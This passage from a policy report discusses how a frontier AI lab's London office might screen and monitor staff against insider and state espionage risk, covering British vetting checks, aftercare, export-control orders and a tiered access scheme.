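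Better questions also make a flag more likely to be right. If the review of all 1,000 hires wrongly flagged 1% of honest people instead of 5%, about 9% of its flags would be right. Asking about payments, reporting duties and undisclosed posts should produce fewer false alarms, whereas counting every foreign co-author as a warning would produce more, because foreign co-authors are so common in research.

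The review may also catch fewer than the assumed half of all agents, because a state can coach its agent to answer "none" and leave no published trace. If it caught only one in ten, just 0.4% of the flags in the group of 1,000 would be right.

A flag is therefore a reason to ask more questions, and rarely a reason to refuse someone. Suppose interviews and documents then cleared nine in ten of the innocent people flagged, but not the agent. Five innocent people would remain under suspicion alongside the agent. Even then, limiting access while enquiries continue is easier to justify than an accusation. Treating innocent staff as suspects could also create the disaffection that CPNI found in many insider cases.

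### Insiders who held clearances

National security vetting examines far more than BPSS, but people who pass it can still betray their employers. City Security Magazine's *The changing face of Insider Risk* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, believes its contractor Edward Snowden took 1.7 million documents in 2013. The documents contained highly classified information, which he could access only because he had security clearance. Some people regard Snowden as a whistleblower, but whatever his motive, vetting did not prevent him from taking the documents.

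The consequences can also be violent. On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a civilian contractor with a Secret clearance, entered the Washington Navy Yard with a valid pass, killed 12 people and injured four. INSA (2020) uses the case to argue that organisations should share information about worrying behaviour. The US Department of Defense's review examined problems from his 2007 background investigation to his disturbing behaviour in the weeks before the attack.

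In NPSA's British example, a man left a job in the defence industry and some months later emailed sensitive military information, some of it classified, to people not authorised to see it. He believed that the police had failed to investigate two homophobic assaults on him, and he had started carrying weapons. While he still worked in the sector, he was detained for psychiatric assessment and later received a suspended sentence for having a hammer and a machete in public.

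The man was convicted years after he was recruited, so a check at recruitment could not have found the conviction. A new basic certificate soon after he was sentenced probably would have. NPSA thinks early help from a manager might have changed his mind, but someone would have had to notice how he was coping, which a certificate would not have shown.

These cases show that a lab should not expect a clearance to solve the problem, but they leave out everyone whom vetting rejected or deterred, so they are not evidence that vetting is useless. UK Security Vetting relies on further measures, which it calls aftercare, to keep a clearance up to date. A private lab can copy much of this aftercare even though it cannot obtain the clearance.

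### Reporting changes after hiring

BPSS has no expiry date, so a ten-year-old file could still meet the standard even if the employee has since changed jobs twice within the company and taken a paid post abroad. An employer that wants to know about such changes needs its own rules.

UK Security Vetting requires clearance holders at CTC level or above to report certain changes. A private employer needs a good reason for each question it asks, so it should not copy the whole list of changes.

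| Change | Rule for clearance holders | What a private lab could reasonably ask |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest, such as an outside job | Report it | The same, of everyone in a sensitive post |
| Arrest, caution or conviction | Report it, except for minor road traffic offences | New unspent convictions that are relevant to the post |
| Major change in finances | Report it at SC or DV level | Only in posts that already justify a financial check |
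| New partner or divorce | Report it | Nothing about the relationship; ask whether anyone is pressing for information |
| New nationality | Report it | Only for right to work or a specific legal or contractual rule |

UK Security Vetting tells clearance holders that it treats failing to report an incident more seriously than admitting to one. A lab should adopt the same principle.

Even with clear rules, many people will not report a suspicious approach. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sent employees three messages based on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more obvious than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate at no more than 39%. If a recruiter approached three colleagues and each independently had a 39% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 77%. The company needs only one person to report, so this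 is a good argument for telling all staff what such messages look like.

### Line managers and annual reviews

Holders of the three highest clearances, eSC, DV and eDV, complete an annual security appraisal, and their supervisor fills in part of it. The department can suspend the clearance of a holder who ignores reminders. A lab could hold a similar yearly conversation with staff who can access its most valuable files, covering outside work, foreign obligations, approaches from strangers and difficulties at work.

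Line managers see their staff every week, so they are well placed to notice changes. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) lists personal problems and declining work among the factors that raise the risk of an insider act. It also lists the company's own failings, such as poor management and ineffective grievance procedures. A manager who resolves a dispute about pay or credit may therefore do more for security than one who only watches for suspicious behaviour.

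Some of NPSA's warning signs are much more useful than others. Its list for managers includes self-importance, arrogance and restlessness, which could describe plenty of successful researchers. Because these traits are common, most people who show them will be innocent. Unauthorised handling of sensitive material and unusual IT activity are more specific, and an employer can check them against records. NPSA warns managers not to use any sign in isolation and not to discriminate.

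Managers may also notice a problem and do nothing. According to NPSA, this is because acting takes time and managers may not feel supported or may not understand what they are signing off. A lab can make it easier for them to act by naming one person outside the team to receive concerns. That person can compare a manager's observation with access logs and earlier reports, which addresses a problem CPNI found, the failure to share information. Staff also need a confidential way to report their manager, and the lab has to investigate fairly because some reports will be malicious.

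### Renewed checks on promotion or transfer

NPSA advises further screening when an employee moves to a post with more responsibility, and its training modules also list the end of a probation period as a time for it. The new checks need not repeat everything. One proper check of a degree is enough because it does not change, but criminal records, outside jobs and finances can change.

A promotion in name only may not change someone's access, while a sideways move could give them access to model weights for the first time. NPSA also warns that people who change posts may accumulate access they no longer need. Employers can therefore use each transfer to remove old permissions as well as run new checks.

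For the most sensitive posts, an employer could renew checks on a fixed schedule, even if nobody changes post. At the current fee of £20, yearly basic certificates for 50 people would cost £1,000 a year. Renewal would have been a cheap way to discover the defence worker's suspended sentence, though it would have found nothing on Ding. NPSA says employers should not use these checks in an investigation or disciplinary case, which is another reason to fix the schedule in advance.

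### Leaving the company

People can still do harm after their job ends if they keep their access. NPSA describes a contractor at a sewerage company who resented not having his contract renewed. He still had remote access to the pumps and used it to send sewage into public areas. Closing his account on his last day would have prevented this, however angry he was and whatever his original screening had found.

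Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) studied insider theft of intellectual property and recommended both exit procedures and monitoring of material that leaves the company's network. The *Common Sense Guide*, which draws on 1,314 insider incidents, also advises employers to have a full procedure for departing staff. An exit interview can remind people of their duties and reveal a grievance, but someone who has already taken files is unlikely to mention it.

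Ding uploaded files for a year and downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he left, so closing his account on his last day would have been too late. When someone with access to valuable files resigns, the employer should reduce that access at once and review what they have copied, including files copied well before they resigned.

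## Adapting the model to a frontier AI lab

Frontier labs already screen their recruits, but they publish little about how. Most public information comes from candidate privacy notices, job advertisements and press reports, and the press reports are mainly about American offices.

### What the labs disclose

Anthropic gives the fullest account of its British checks, in its privacy notices. Under Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025), the company may ask referees to confirm a recruit's employment and qualifications. It may also search lists of sanctioned people and "politically exposed persons", whose public positions make bribery a particular risk. Where relevant to the role, it may obtain a basic criminal record check. A newer version, Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (AU, UK, EU, CH, KR and JP)*, also limits criminal record checks to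 certain roles.

With the usual identity and right-to-work documents, this comes close to BPSS. Anthropic adds the sanctions search but does not check everyone's criminal record. The vetting sections of the two notices do not mention foreign funding or obligations to a foreign institution. However, a privacy notice lists what an employer may collect, so the notices don't show how thoroughly Anthropic checks a particular recruit or what it asks at interview.

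Anthropic records only a pass or fail for the criminal record check. This protects the candidate's privacy, but BPSS requires weighing the age and relevance of an offence. A manager who sees only "fail" cannot do that, so someone has to do it before the result is recorded.

Less is public about the other two labs with large London offices, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In June 2024, PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and potential hires more strictly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a later Financial Times report that mentioned "enhanced vetting" at OpenAI. There appears to be no public account of how either lab screens people in London.

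The labs have since hired specialists. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A careful identity check is a good defence against applicants using false identities, but not against pressure on staff after they are hired.

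The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, is a useful comparison. It recruits from the same pool of researchers as frontier labs, but as a government body it must apply BPSS and can obtain clearances. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and not every role needs vetting. One post, described in AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, requires SC and a willingness to undergo DV. Another, on chemical and biological risks, is open only to people who can meet the DV criteria, which are "largely restricted to UK nationals" according to AISI's *Research Scientist*.

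The government therefore hires internationally for most of its technical AI work and reserves the strictest vetting for a few posts. A private lab can divide its posts in the same way, but it cannot replicate the security clearances.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer. It needed a licence to restore any foreign national's access, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

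No employee had done anything wrong. Officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon had raised, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's foreign staff had lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for eighteen days because of their nationality, regardless of any checks they had passed.

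A London office is particularly exposed to such an order because British citizens are foreign nationals under American law. A British engineer with DV clearance would have lost access along with a colleague who had arrived in London a month earlier.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters (carried by the Miami Herald) that AI companies generally provide remote access to their models, and that the export regulations do not control remote access. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support this view. One Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order. The head of the responsible bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A lab that receives such a letter still has to comply while the courts decide, because Commerce threatened criminal and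 civil penalties.

The wider policy is also unsettled. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models at American labs, but industry objections kept the idea out of a presidential order in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting.

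Agencies could have met the 3 October deadline without vetting anyone, because vetting is only one of several forms of help on the list. Companies gain no right to demand vetting, and the memorandum does not mention labs' overseas offices.

### When showing a file to a colleague counts as an export

American export law has long affected whom a company can put on a project. If an employer in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If the engineer from India worked in San Francisco and a colleague there showed her a controlled design, that would count as an export to India. Under ordinary British controls, the same conversation in London would not be an export. However, American rules can also apply to American technology abroad, so the London office of an American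 lab has to consider both systems.

The rule applies only to controlled technology, which most lab employees never need. AI complicates this because a model can produce controlled information on request. Just Security gives the example of testing, before release, whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model's answers could be controlled even if the model is not, and the tester would be the first to read them.

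Companies in other industries deal with deemed exports through a technology control plan, a written procedure that determines who may see what. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security suggests that AI labs also log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer, because a log of opened files would miss information that a model generates.

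If someone needs controlled technology, the employer may have to apply for a licence for that person, and must keep them away from the work until the government decides. Existing exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The separate rules on military technology, known as ITAR, are stricter and include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

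Yet ITAR also includes a provision that resembles a foreign-ties review. For certain transfers to foreign organisations, nationality alone does not bar an employee. The organisation can either rely on a clearance from its own government or check whether the employee has "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. American officials therefore sometimes accept an employer's screening instead of a clearance, even in weapons regulation.

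### Screening with tight limits on access

One view is that British-style screening is enough for a lab, as long as few people can reach anything dangerous. Supporters can cite CPNI's finding that most insider acts were committed by people who had joined without malicious intent, and can add that limits on access protect against agents, angry employees and stolen passwords.

Limiting access also reduces the risk that a foreign agent can copy the model weights. Suppose a lab has 400 employees and one person in 500 acts for a foreign state, as in the earlier illustration. If every employee could copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them was an agent would be 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 55%. If only 20 could, it would be about 4%. The lab could also require two of those 20 to approve every transfer. An agent would then need an accomplice, and the chance that the group contained at least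 two agents would be less than 0.1%.

| People able to copy the weights | Share who are agents | Chance of at least one agent | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 500 | 55% | 19% |
| 20 | 1 in 500 | 4% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 1 in 50 | 33% | 6% |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 18% | 1.7% |

The argument is weaker in the lower rows, because agents may be much more common among the 20 than in the company as a whole. If the rate were 1 in 50, there would be a 6% chance that the group included at least two agents, enough to defeat joint approval. If a review then removed half of the agents, the rate would fall to about 1 in 100 and that chance to 1.7%, so background checks and joint approval reinforce each other.

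The calculation also assumes that agents join independently. A state could place two people deliberately, or one agent could persuade an honest colleague to approve a transfer that looks routine.

Limits on access do less to protect knowledge. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a framework for protecting model weights, with five security levels matched to increasingly capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the framework to the techniques behind the models. They point out that weights can stay on a few secured servers, while techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The specialists they consulted thought that attackers at every level of capability could easily exploit human sources.

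### Foreign-ties reviews and government help

A second view accepts the British checks as a floor, but adds questions about foreign ties for sensitive posts and asks the government for information that no employer can find. Just Security makes the most detailed case for this, with three levels of scrutiny:

- Most staff need only a check of their immigration or citizenship status and a search of official lists, such as sanctions lists.
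- People who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, need a review of their substantive foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, with criteria adapted from those for American clearances.

According to Just Security, the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force also proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls in its standard for AI security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an insider-threat programme at the third of their five levels, and think frontier labs can probably begin work on that level now. None of these proposals relies solely on a single check at recruitment for staff in the most sensitive roles.

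The lowest screening level in the Just Security proposal is weaker than BPSS because it doesn't include employment history or criminal record checks. A North Korean applicant with a convincing stolen identity might pass it. A lab should therefore keep the four BPSS checks for everyone and use the proposal to decide what to add.

A lab can find out that a candidate once worked at a foreign institute, but perhaps only an intelligence agency knows that the institute recruits spies. Just Security suggests that the government keep such information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation on access. This would protect the agency's sources, but the candidate could not correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name.

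The arrangement would be especially awkward in London, where a lab would have a weak defence against a rejected candidate's discrimination claim if it could say only that an American agency had advised against them. The lab would do better to treat a warning as a reason to make its own enquiries, and to base any refusal on what it finds. Britain has no published equivalent of the American offer.

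Some of the American criteria also need changing before a lab uses them in Britain. "Substantive contacts" can include continuing contact with a country's nationals, which would count against any researcher who regularly phones parents from that country. The Home Office used similar reasoning against Patel. A British form should instead cover payments, obligations and pressure, which are also better evidence of a conflict.

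### Clearance or nationality limits for the most sensitive posts

Supporters of a stricter view argue that neither of these approaches would stop a determined state from placing a well-prepared agent, and that the loss of the weights would be permanent. They can also point out that the British government does not give people with only BPSS regular access to SECRET material, and that its own AISI requires its chemical and biological researcher to be eligible for DV.

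RAND's work supports part of this argument. At the two highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard personnel vetting, isolated facilities, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They think some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Their framework lists the measures needed against each kind of attacker, and each lab decides which attackers to defend against, so they do not say that every lab needs the measures at the highest levels. They advise labs that may eventually need these levels to start planning now, because a personnel security programme can take years to build.

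However, clearance and nationality limits are separate measures, and the case for clearance is much stronger. Vetters investigate each individual. An employer that only bars a nationality does not, so it would turn away Daniel and hire Clare, despite her payments from a foreign state.

Nationality limits would also exclude many of a lab's best candidates. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and a count in which 38% of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. These figures describe prominent researchers rather than lab employees, but labs recruit from the same group.

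Anthropic told investors that tighter immigration policies could harm its recruitment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The company has an interest in easier visas, and limiting 20 posts would do far less damage than limiting hiring. But an ambitious researcher may not join a lab where their nationality bars them from the most important work. Researchers who leave for a rival country take their knowledge with them, which is itself a security loss.

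The disagreement is mostly about the small number of staff who can move the model weights. Clearance would be a valuable addition for them, and a lab should pursue any lawful route to it. Until a government opens one, the lab's best substitute is to make the group very small, investigate its members thoroughly and let none of them act alone. For staff who use unreleased models but cannot copy them, foreign-ties reviews and logging are a proportionate addition to BPSS.

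### What carries over to California

Many labs with London offices have their headquarters in California, so a single policy for both places would be convenient. Anthropic already lists similar checks in both. Its *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the United States, includes references, sanctions searches and, for relevant roles, basic criminal record checks. The policy also allows the company to monitor anything staff create, send or download on its systems, as far as the law permits.

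The purpose of each British check carries over better than the records behind it.

| British measure | Use in California |
|---|---|
| Comparing a recruit's face with an identity document | The same |
| Home Office share code | None; the employer checks permission to work in the United States |
| PAYE tax record | Only for past jobs in Britain |
| Basic certificate from DBS | No substitute for an American record check |
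| References and proof of qualifications | The same, with independently found contact details |
| Questions about foreign funding and obligations | Usable after advice on American employment law |
| Limits on access, joint approval and logging | The same |

The value of a record depends on where the person has lived, not where the office is. A PAYE record is still good evidence about an engineer who moves from London to San Francisco. A London recruiter hiring someone from San Francisco needs American evidence.

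California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also requires an employer that obtains an investigative report from a third party to tell the candidate in writing what the enquiry covers, get written authorisation and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it describes.

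Lyons has a point that an agent could learn from a copy of the report what the investigators had missed, but an honest candidate could use it to correct a false match. A candidate in London has a comparable right to see the file under data protection law, so a lab would not avoid the problem by screening in Britain.

Just Security proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive jobs. Without that change, a lab can still ask candidates directly about their funding and obligations, which requires no secret report, and check the answers against their publications. It cannot easily commission a private intelligence file on a candidate and keep it from them.

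### A lab of 400 people

Suppose a London lab has 400 staff, including contractors. Of these, 280 have ordinary posts, 100 use unreleased models, and 20 can move model weights or disable a model's safeguards. The lab groups people by what their accounts allow them to do, so a contracted systems administrator may be among the 20 while the finance director is among the 280.

The scheme below combines the British checks with the graded approach of the American proposals. The delays are rough estimates for a recruit who has lived in more than one country.

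| | 280 in ordinary posts | 100 using unreleased models | 20 able to move weights or disable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | The four BPSS checks and a sanctions search | Also five years of history, a search of publications, police certificates from abroad and a foreign-ties review | Also a financial check, referees the lab finds itself, a long interview and yearly renewal |
| Who decides | Head of personnel | Head of security, with a second signature from outside the hiring team | A director who does not run research, advised by the head of security |
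| Likely delay | One to three weeks | Four to eight weeks | Two to three months |
| If a check is unfinished | Start without confidential research; review after eight weeks | Start on released models only; review after eight weeks | No access until it is complete |

The engineer from India would apply for one of the 100 posts. If her references were good but her Singapore police certificate was late, she could start on the lab's released models. After eight weeks, the head of security would have to accept other evidence, set a new date or end the arrangement. Her manager could not give her the access in the meantime.

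The lab should normally fill the group of 20 from the group of 100. A three-month delay matters little when someone is already doing useful work, and by then the lab has seen how they handle sensitive material. The lab still has to run the extra checks, since a patient agent could wait for promotion.

Joint approval matters more for this group than any single check. Two people should approve each transfer of weights and each change to the safeguards, and a third should review the logs. The software should enforce these rules in a way that administrators cannot switch off, because the rules must restrain them too. If the lab wins a government contract that allows some of the 20 to obtain SC or DV, it should keep these controls in place alongside the clearance.

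The screening would require modest amounts of money and staff time. Basic certificates for all 400 people would cost £8,000, and yearly renewals for the 20 would cost £400. If a foreign-ties review wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, it would produce about six false alarms among the 120 in sensitive posts, or about 20 if it covered the whole company. If each yearly declaration took half an hour to review and each false alarm took ten hours to resolve, reviewing only the sensitive posts would take about 120 hours a year, or a little over three weeks of one person's time. Foreign police certificates and long interviews would add to that.

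An American-owned lab also needs a plan for another order like the one in June. It should be able to identify everyone with access to a given model and remove that access for one group without shutting the model down. This requires a record of citizenship, which the lab should keep apart from the screening files so that nobody uses it as a measure of trust. The lab should also decide in advance which older models the affected staff could use. It needs legal advice in London before it restricts British employees because they are not American, since an American order is not an automatic defence under the Equality Act.

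### Signs that the scheme is failing

The head of security can count most of the warning signs each month, such as the number of people who still have temporary arrangements after their review date. A few late police certificates are normal, but if a quarter of new researchers are overdue, the restrictions have become a formality. Exceptions for senior recruits are worse, because those people often get the widest access.

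Growth in the most sensitive group is also easy to miss, since each addition seems reasonable. If each member had a one in 50 chance of being an agent, expanding the group from 20 people to 60 would raise the chance of it containing at least two agents from 6% to about 34%. The lab should remove people from the group when their project ends, and the director should have to justify any increase in its size.

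The lab should also worry if it receives no reports at all. Among 120 people with international careers, some will take on outside work or receive an odd approach each year. If nobody declares anything, staff probably fear the consequences or ignore the form. The lab can test this by sending staff a harmless fake recruiter message, as MITRE did, and counting how many people report it.

The head of personnel should compare flags, delays and refusals by nationality. A difference does not prove discrimination, because some groups will have more foreign funding to declare. But if staff from one country regularly wait longer than others who gave the same answers, the reviewers are treating nationality as evidence. The lab should also track how many good candidates withdraw during the checks, and ask them why.

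The most serious sign is a mismatch between the access logs and the list of people the lab has screened. If someone outside the 120 has used an unreleased model, the lab should close the account that day and find out who granted the access. It should then search for other accounts with the same permission.
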